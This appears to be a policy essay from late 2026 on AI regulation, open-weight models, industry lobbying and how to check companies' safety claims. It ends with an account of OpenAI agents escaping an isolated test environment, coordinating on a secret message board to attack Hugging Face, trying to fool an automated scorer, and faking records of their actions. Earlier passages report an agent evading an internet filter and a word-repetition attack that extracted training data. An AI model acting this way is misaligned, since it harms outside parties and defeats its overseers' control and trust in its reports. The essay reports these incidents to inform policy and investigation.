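Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered within days in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals and would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

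He mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. Such a government could keep its best model secret, so open weights hardly matter to this danger. He also feared that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and he thought open models might be riskier in this respect. He proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

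Amodei rejected the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions before a release.

His opposition to a ban deserves some credit, because a ban would have helped Anthropic. But all three of his proposals would also burden Anthropic's competitors. Chip controls slow Chinese developers, and limits on distillation protect Anthropic's investment. Compulsory tests would probably be harder for open developers to pass, because a closed developer can rely on filters and monitoring, while an open one has to assume that users will remove the safeguards. That extra difficulty reflects a real difference in risk, but it would still favour Anthropic.

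David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, is among the critics who warn that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture. Sacks was making a prediction by Wei and colleagues' strict test of capture, since no such rule existed yet. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* went further and accused Anthropic of wanting to make a temporary lead in coding permanent. The magazine showed that the company had a motive, but said little about whether the dangers Amodei described were real.

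Amodei acknowledged that his testing proposal would have to be global, including China, to be effective. If the United States alone adopted it, the tests could delay American open models while criminals downloaded Chinese ones.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024, California tried to impose safety duties on both open and closed developers. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and later drafts added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers would have had to assess, before releasing such a model, whether it could help cause a disaster, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. They would also have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down.

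Open developers objected most to the shutdown duty, because the first draft defined a shutdown to include copies and modified versions, and a developer cannot switch off a model on someone else's computer. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty covered only copies under the developer's control. In the final text, the original developer also stopped being responsible for a modified version once someone else had spent more than $10 million retraining the model.

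Removing a model's safeguards can cost a few thousand dollars, far below the $10 million threshold, so the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters caused by the modified versions. A closed developer could do this by monitoring its users, but an open developer could act only before release, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or keeping the weights private.

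In August 2024 Wiener softened the bill again, partly in response to Anthropic. He dropped a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for false statements, and limited most lawsuits to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both Meta, which released open models, and OpenAI, which at the time sold closed ones, opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

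AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) made the open developers' general case against such laws. It argued that exemptions for cheap models help only until an open model crosses the threshold, when its developer faces liability for what strangers do with it. It also argued that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, a claim that is much harder to maintain after the hacking tests of 2026. Still, it accepted that governments might require outside tests before a release and a written explanation of the decision, which is close to Amodei's third proposal. The remaining disagreement is about uncertain results, because the article would allow a release unless there was good evidence of unacceptable harm.

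### The complaint about distillation

Companies often make smaller versions of their own models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. American developers complain that Chinese companies distill American models without permission and on an industrial scale. According to Amodei, this lets Chinese companies come within a few months of the best American models with far fewer chips than they would otherwise need.

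In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The House report says that federal investigations also found fraudulent accounts and networks that disguised where requests came from. Much of the evidence is in company records and classified briefings that outsiders can't examine.

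Even if these accusations are true, they do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from copying. A security practitioner's blog post, *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, describes a test in which GLM-5.1 beat Opus 4.6, the model it had allegedly copied, at finding and exploiting known flaws. The test had only ten scenarios, but it suggests that some of GLM-5.1's ability came from Z.ai's own work.

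US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has said that his agency regards Chinese distillation as theft of intellectual property. Axios reported fears that this approach could also restrict models that their developers had built independently. Officials can see a published model's answers but not its training data, and a model might resemble Claude only because it learned from the many Claude-written texts on the web. If 10 of 100 open models were copies, and a test caught 9 of them but wrongly flagged a tenth of the other 90, half of the 18 flagged models would not be copies. If developers instead had to prove where all their training data came from, a large company could probably do so more easily than a university.

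Sanctions could also affect companies that had copied nothing. If the government punished Moonshot, Anysphere might have to replace a product it had built legally on Kimi. Both Amodei and the signatories of the July letter say they want targeted remedies. Penalties for fraudulent accounts would be targeted, since a company's access records could prove the offence without comparing models. Developers can also make copying harder. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning.

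### Measures by December 2026

Most of the American measures target Chinese developers rather than open weights in general:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exclusion of DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems | In force |
| Licences for chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal systems and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended in the House report of 20 November |
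| Compulsory disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in the administration |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened in July, with none reported |
| Support for American open models | Before Congress |

Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a proposed federal ban that would also cover contractors' government work. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials hoped compulsory disclosure would discourage companies from using Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) covers a bill in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

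The House report combines two fears. The first is that Chinese models might serve Beijing's interests in ways that ordinary tests miss, which is a good reason to keep them away from power grids and government files. Uren finds this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system might have hidden flaws, and notes that DoorDash already treats its models' outputs as untrusted. The second fear is that American companies will become dependent on China. Beijing can't withdraw a model they have already downloaded, but it could withhold later versions, and the House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

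Uren prefers the report's proposal to build a competitive American alternative. That would reduce dependence on China and give customers more choice, but it would do nothing about misuse, because criminals could download an American model just as easily.

Controls on chips apply before a developer has any weights to release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. But US policy on chips has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200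 shipments to China. In late November, members of both parties were trying to add tighter limits to the annual defence bill. A proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, but the House-passed version contained no comparable ban, Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

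## Safety laws and a slower pace, as sought by leading companies

Tighter limits on chip exports to China would burden Anthropic and OpenAI very little, but a company that asks for a domestic safety law will have to obey it too. The company can still gain if the law burdens its competitors more.

For example, suppose a law makes AI developers pay for a yearly safety assessment that costs $5 million regardless of the company's size.

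| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if the law exempts companies below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 million | 50% | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the assessment would barely affect the largest company but would probably put the smallest out of business. The exemption spares the smallest, but the company at the threshold still pays a share of its revenue a hundred times as large as the largest company does. A company that grows from $490 million to $510 million would spend a quarter of its extra revenue on the assessment. The law is therefore hardest on mid-sized challengers. Real duties are less uniform, since a company with ten models has more to test than a company with one.

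New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, have this kind of exemption. New York's maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers, a financial news site. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every half hour, so the law would deter it mainly through bad publicity.

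A company's revenue shows what it can afford but is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A developer that gives away a very capable model may earn too little to fall under the law. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would partly close this gap. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the proposal would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

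### State laws and their supporters

The state laws mostly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The laws differ in how quickly developers must report incidents and whether outsiders must check the developers' work.

| | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | None required | In force since January 2026 |
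| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new state centre evaluates models and helps review safety plans | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duty to report | Independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | | Independent evaluations every four months | Senate passed a package with AI safety rules in July 2026 |

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed it. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed comparable federal or European rules. Both companies expressed support for New York's law when the governor signed it that December and said they would prefer a national one.

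The companies disagreed over AI rules in Massachusetts, which the state Senate included in an economic development package. The Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026) calls the rules "commonsense guardrails". The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that large developers would have to hire the evaluators themselves. Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the proposal would cause confusion. Confusion is a real problem when several states set different deadlines for the same report, but a company could also make this complaint because it dislikes a strict rule.

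One expert told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. SB 53 fits this description fairly well, since Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023 and the duty to publish one added little expense. But most of its main competitors had published similar policies, and the law exempts small companies from its heaviest duties, so the advantage over any particular rival was probably small.

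The details of a law can also change after companies and the public have formed an opinion of it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the range of employees it protects for exposing a danger. This is a serious loss, because employees may be the only people who can tell outsiders that a company's safety claims are false.

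### Lobbying in public and in private

Lobbying records show that industry has far more access to officials than its critics do. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. That year, 77 percent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry.

These counts don't show what the lobbyists asked for. The researchers concluded that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, so a company can endorse a bill while an association it helps fund tries to defeat it.

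Companies using AI policy against their competitors came up in only three of the 17 interviews, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said in early 2024 that developers had not yet turned their products into a successful business, which is no longer true. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The other thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This still holds, since a $5 million assessment would add half a percent to the cost of such a run.

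Political donations show more clearly what people in the industry want, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies are all plotting together to get strict rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many state AI laws and campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations don't prove what OpenAI wanted.

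### Anthropic's draft federal law

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The bill would make large developers test their models, publish safety plans and submit to independent evaluators. It would also let the government block a model, but only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists three sources of danger that would count: cyberattacks, biological weapons and a model escaping its developer's control.

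Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other agency could halt it on its own. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Safety advocates were angry. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He and others compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced that summer. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, found the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than its competitors had. But he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act in two important ways. It gave officials almost no power to write further rules, and it limited their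 power to shut down a model in an emergency.

Bullock also offered the best defence of those limits. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as writing that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse those two powers. The Fable 5 letter and the dispute with the Pentagon gave Anthropic good reason to worry about this, and also a selfish reason to propose the limits.

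Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He said the company had taken the thresholds for death and damage from California law, and that the draft would not replace export controls. If he is right about export controls, Lutnick could have sent the June letter even if the draft had been law. Cimino also said states would keep their laws on children, whistleblowers and liability, and promised to revise the language on pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law.

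In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded by Cimino's comparison of the procedure to emergency rules for workplace safety and chemicals, and answered that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted officials to be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. That seems better if the hearing follows within days, because it limits both the danger from the model and the time a vindictive official could keep it off the market.

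The timing on pre-emption was awkward too. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Critics of the draft disputed whether it was strong enough to justify overriding the states.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which is sympathetic to Sacks, reports that in August 2026 he attacked a proposed body for testing models before release, which Amodei supported. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences,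 and expected it to delay American models while China moved ahead. He also said job losses and loss of control were legitimate worries, but the evidence didn't support Anthropic's more dramatic versions of them.

Sacks and Hashim can't both be right about how strict the same rule is. But a company may want a law strict enough to restrain its competitors and narrow enough to protect it from the government. The October draft has some of both. If the bill keeps the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, it would not cover start-ups below them, so its main private benefit to Anthropic would be protection from officials and from stricter states. This is closer to the weak regulation that most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared than to the barriers that Sacks describes.

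### Calls for a slower pace

Some company leaders also asked for a way to slow AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in June 2026 that the company wanted to be able to take its foot off the accelerator and brake. In July, Representative Ted Lieu proposed formal responses to AI incidents, which could range from an initial slowdown to a complete stop, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

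Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and Trump dismissed such calls as "negative forces". Grande (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their demands for tighter rules.

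Whether a common limit would help the leading company depends on how the limit is designed. If the leader's best model is two months ahead of its nearest competitor's and everyone stops training for six months, the competitor needs eight months to match that model instead of two. Meanwhile, the leader can keep selling the best product without paying to develop a better one. If the limit is instead a six-month ceiling at the leader's present level, others can keep training until they reach it. The nearest competitor catches up after two months, and the leader has to compete on price for the remaining four.

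The leader would therefore prefer a general stop, while its competitors would prefer a ceiling. Amodei's second step leaves this choice open. In October Cimino said Anthropic was still working out whether and how it could turn the essay's ideas into legislation, so nobody could yet say whom any resulting law would favour.

A limit that bound only American companies would probably hurt the leaders most. The best open models, most of them Chinese, were about four months behind by Epoch's estimate. If their developers kept up their pace, they would catch up during a six-month American pause and then move ahead. They might slow down if they had been relying on distillation, but the leaders would still be taking a large risk. Kristy Loke's suspicion about the timing of these calls is therefore reasonable only if the companies expected the limit to bind China too, or expected Congress never to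 pass it.

The leading companies also have more to lose from a pause than smaller ones, because they pay for the most computers and have promised investors rapid growth. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's share-offering filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. A general pause would interrupt that cycle and hurt the staff, since nearly 600 Anthropic employees made more than $100 million each from their stock options, according to an estimate in Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026). OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares.

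Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from restricting supply together. Max von Thun, who warned of a "safety cartel", told Tom's Hardware that the leading companies "don't have huge moats", meaning that little protects them from cheaper competitors. He preferred legislated duties, like those in the European Union's AI Act, to limits that the companies set for themselves.

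### Pauses at the companies' own expense

A company that stops its own work gives better evidence of its beliefs than one that asks everyone to stop. OpenAI paused its own work several times in 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training got around an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal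 tests.

Anthropic made a smaller sacrifice. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

These decisions cost money and took time, and they gave no direct advantage over anyone. They are hard to explain if the companies thought the danger was only a story for regulators. But both companies had other reasons to act. An agent that breaks into strangers' computers exposes its maker to lawsuits, and few businesses would buy a model that exceeds its instructions. Both companies also kept selling their existing models. The August pause lasted two weeks, about a ninth of a four-month lead, so it did not test whether OpenAI would give up its position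 for safety.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk until it had the required protections, even if competitors went ahead. In February 2026 it removed the promise to pause on its own, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is consistent with Anthropic's later call for a common limit. The change also means that Anthropic now promises to make the largest sacrifice only under conditions that it doesn't control and that may never arise.

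The change shows the weakness of a voluntary pledge, since the company removed this one as competition grew and before it sold shares. SB 53 would not have prevented the removal, because it requires developers to follow their published safety plans but lets them revise a plan if they publish and explain the revision.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published an open letter against Anthropic on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, although the company has weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

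At least 80 people had signed the petition by the first day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the organisers later counted more than 1,000. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, who said Anthropic was "pedal to the metal" on self-improving AI. People who want AI built as fast as possible signed alongside AI safety researchers and ethicists, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

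The evidence for the charges varies. Anthropic weakened its pledge in February, and its share filing supports the claim that it presents self-improvement to investors as an advantage. The charge about self-serving regulation is less clearly supported. The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Anthropic sought changes to SB 1047 in 2024, but it later endorsed SB 53. The October draft is better evidence, because it would have removed state audit duties that apply to Anthropic. None of this shows that Claude is less safe than its competitors, and Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the letter is not a technical test of the models.

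Some signatories have competing interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. But most of the scientists and philosophers who signed have no obvious financial stake, and the charges are based largely on public documents.

Anthropic did not immediately comment on the letter to The National. It has answered such criticism for years by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway and that the world is safer with careful developers in the lead. It can also point to its legal structure, which requires its board to weigh a public mission against profit and lets an independent trust elect most of the directors, even after the share sale. On the first day of trading, Amodei said the outcome "depends on the choices made by the people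 building AI". His critics would presumably agree with that, but they object to the choices Anthropic has made.

Opponents can also use companies' warnings against them in court. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to stop what they call an "unlawful path to disaster", and the complaint quotes leaders of all five companies on the dangers of AI. A company that exaggerates a danger to impress regulators therefore gives its opponents evidence.

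### Who funds the safety groups

*AISN #86*, from Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, also argues that researchers and safety groups hesitate to criticise Anthropic because they fear losing grants or jobs. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, so the company's stock market launch could greatly increase their influence over the field.

The newsletter goes too far when it calls Anthropic's leadership roughly the sole funder of AI safety work. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has long been one of the largest donors. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, which supports the broader worry about conflicts of interest. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) makes a similar complaint from the political right, noting that Moskovitz's foundation helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at newspapers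 including *The Guardian*. Wilcox does not show that the money changed any article.

Donors can influence a debate without changing anyone's mind. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying others to change their views. Each grantee may then be sincere and independent, while those who disagree find it harder to get funding. The heads of several safety groups signed the November letter, so fear of losing money has not silenced the whole field. But nobody can count the people who agreed with the letter and decided not to sign.

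## How a safety claim can be checked

A safety group funded by a company's founders may be slow to question that company's warnings, so outsiders need their own way to judge how much a warning proves. They can use Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, to work out how far each kind of evidence should change their minds.

### How much a warning proves

Suppose companies have built 100 new models, of which 20 are dangerous. Someone who knows nothing else about a particular model should put the chance that it is dangerous at 20 percent. With invented figures, three kinds of evidence would change that estimate as follows:

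| Evidence | How often it appears if the model is dangerous | How often it appears if the model is harmless | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from a company that gains by it | 90% (18 of 20) | 60% (48 of 80) | 27% |
| A warning against the company's own interest | 60% (12 of 20) | 5% (4 of 80) | 75% |
| A positive result from an independent test | 80% (16 of 20) | 10% (8 of 80) | 67% |

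In the first row, 66 companies give a warning and 18 of them (27 percent) are right, so a self-interested warning is weak evidence of danger. In the second row, fewer companies give a warning even when the danger is real, but hardly any raise a false alarm. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the evidence in the second row than an announcement that also advertises a product is.

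A warning and a later test can be combined to judge how likely a danger is. If an independent test confirms a self-interested warning, the chance of danger rises to 75 percent, and if the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8 percent.

Testing can check a safety claim only if the company doesn't control which results the public sees. Suppose a company that wants its model to look dangerous hires ten testers and publishes a single positive result. If each tester has a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless model, the company will get at least one false alarm about 65 percent of the time. A dangerous model would almost certainly produce a positive result too. The published result therefore raises the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 20 percent to only 28 percent, about as much as the company's own word would. A company that wants its model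 to look safe can do the same with negative results.

### Marginal risk in five steps

A test can confirm a danger without showing how much a release would add to it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a way to estimate this marginal risk. The paper is about open-weight models, but the reasoning applies to any release. A model that finds software flaws can serve as an example, again with invented figures.

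1. Name the threat, including who would attack whom and how. Here, ransomware gangs would use the model to break into hospitals.
2. Find out what the attackers can do already. Say they break into 50 hospitals a year with existing tools.
3. Describe the defences and ask whether they would still work. Hospitals install fixes and keep backups, and programmers could use the same model to find flaws first.
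4. Estimate the added harm. If the model would let the gangs into 90 hospitals, but programmers who use it would prevent 25 of those break-ins, 65 remain. The release adds 15.
5. State the uncertainty. If programmers are slow and prevent only 5 break-ins, the release adds 35. If they are quick and prevent 45, it leaves hospitals slightly safer than before.

If one person warns that the model could let attackers into the computer systems of 90 hospitals, and another replies that gangs attack hospitals anyway, both may be right. They actually disagree about how fast programmers can repair software, and they can investigate that.

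In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse was insufficient to show how much risk open models add. Experiments with a control group can help measure this. In January 2024 OpenAI published an early one, in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on tasks involved in creating a biological threat. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each of the four groups had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It is also weak evidence about later models, which are far more capable.

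The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. Otherwise every step looks small, as it did during the staged release of GPT-2.

### Who gets to look

The hardest of the six questions about any restriction is often who can check the danger, because each kind of examiner depends on someone else.

| Examiner | How they get access | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Mostly by agreement with the developer | Taxpayers | The government, within its agreement with the developer |
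| Non-profit evaluators such as METR | By agreement with the developer | Donors | The evaluator, subject to the developer's redactions |
| Hired auditors | By contract, sometimes because a law requires it | The developer | Usually the developer, unless a law says otherwise |
| Outside researchers | Through the public product or downloaded weights | Universities, employers and donors | The researchers, though a developer can close their accounts |
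| Whistleblowers | Through their jobs | The developer, until they leave | The whistleblower, at some legal risk |

Government institutes have expert staff and no products to sell. Britain's tests of Mythos Preview confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about its hacking ability. In 2025 CAISI, the American centre, found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick on the model could have taken over a user's session, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and later described the episode publicly. But an institute that relies on invitations has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. A government can also want a particular result, as the Commerce Department did when CAISI evaluated DeepSeek.

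METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments. It has disagreed with developers, for example in 2026 over Anthropic's rating of the risk from automated research.

Hired auditors have a more obvious conflict, since the company they examine can choose someone else next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on this conflict among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories then cut their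 pollution. An AI safety audit is harder to recheck than a chimney reading, so the temptation to favor the client may be stronger.

Outside researchers can publish what they like, but a developer's terms of use may forbid the tests they need to run. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asked companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models in good faith. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, includes such a promise for independent evaluators whom a developer admits. Under the code, the developer may not normally delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

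Outside research can show that a safeguard is weaker than it looks. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually printed passages from its training data, which it almost never did in ordinary use. They recovered more than 10,000 such passages for about $200, and gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Many of them worked for Google DeepMind, a competitor, but their affiliation mattered little because other people could test the claim by trying the same request, just as they could have built EFF's DES-cracking machine from its published design.

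Whistleblowers know what a company says internally, but they risk the most by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. An outside tester could not have found this out from the model, which contains no record of who approved its use.

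### The Hugging Face investigations

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much a check of a safety claim depends on the examiner's terms. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Its agents escaped an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July. On 26 August OpenAI published its own, and three outside researchers published another.

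OpenAI's report contains several admissions that are easy to believe because they go against the company's interest. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a server that supplied software packages. They shut it down, and the cyber tests resumed two days later. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI told it that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

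Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company gave the agents. She also found it less technical than Hugging Face's report, which included lines of code and evidence from the affected systems.

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them work in its offices for six days in total. It gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that its agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI hides from its customers. They found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a secret message board and that about 700 of them joined the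 attack on Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

They also corrected the accepted explanation of the motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked and how to fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test, but they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers without the attack. OpenAI's own report still says that agents inferred Hugging Face might host solutions to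 their tasks. Some may have, but better protection of the answers would not have removed the main motive.

The researchers also tested their evidence by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. From this sample, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. They also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. These fakes were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more skilful one might have escaped notice.

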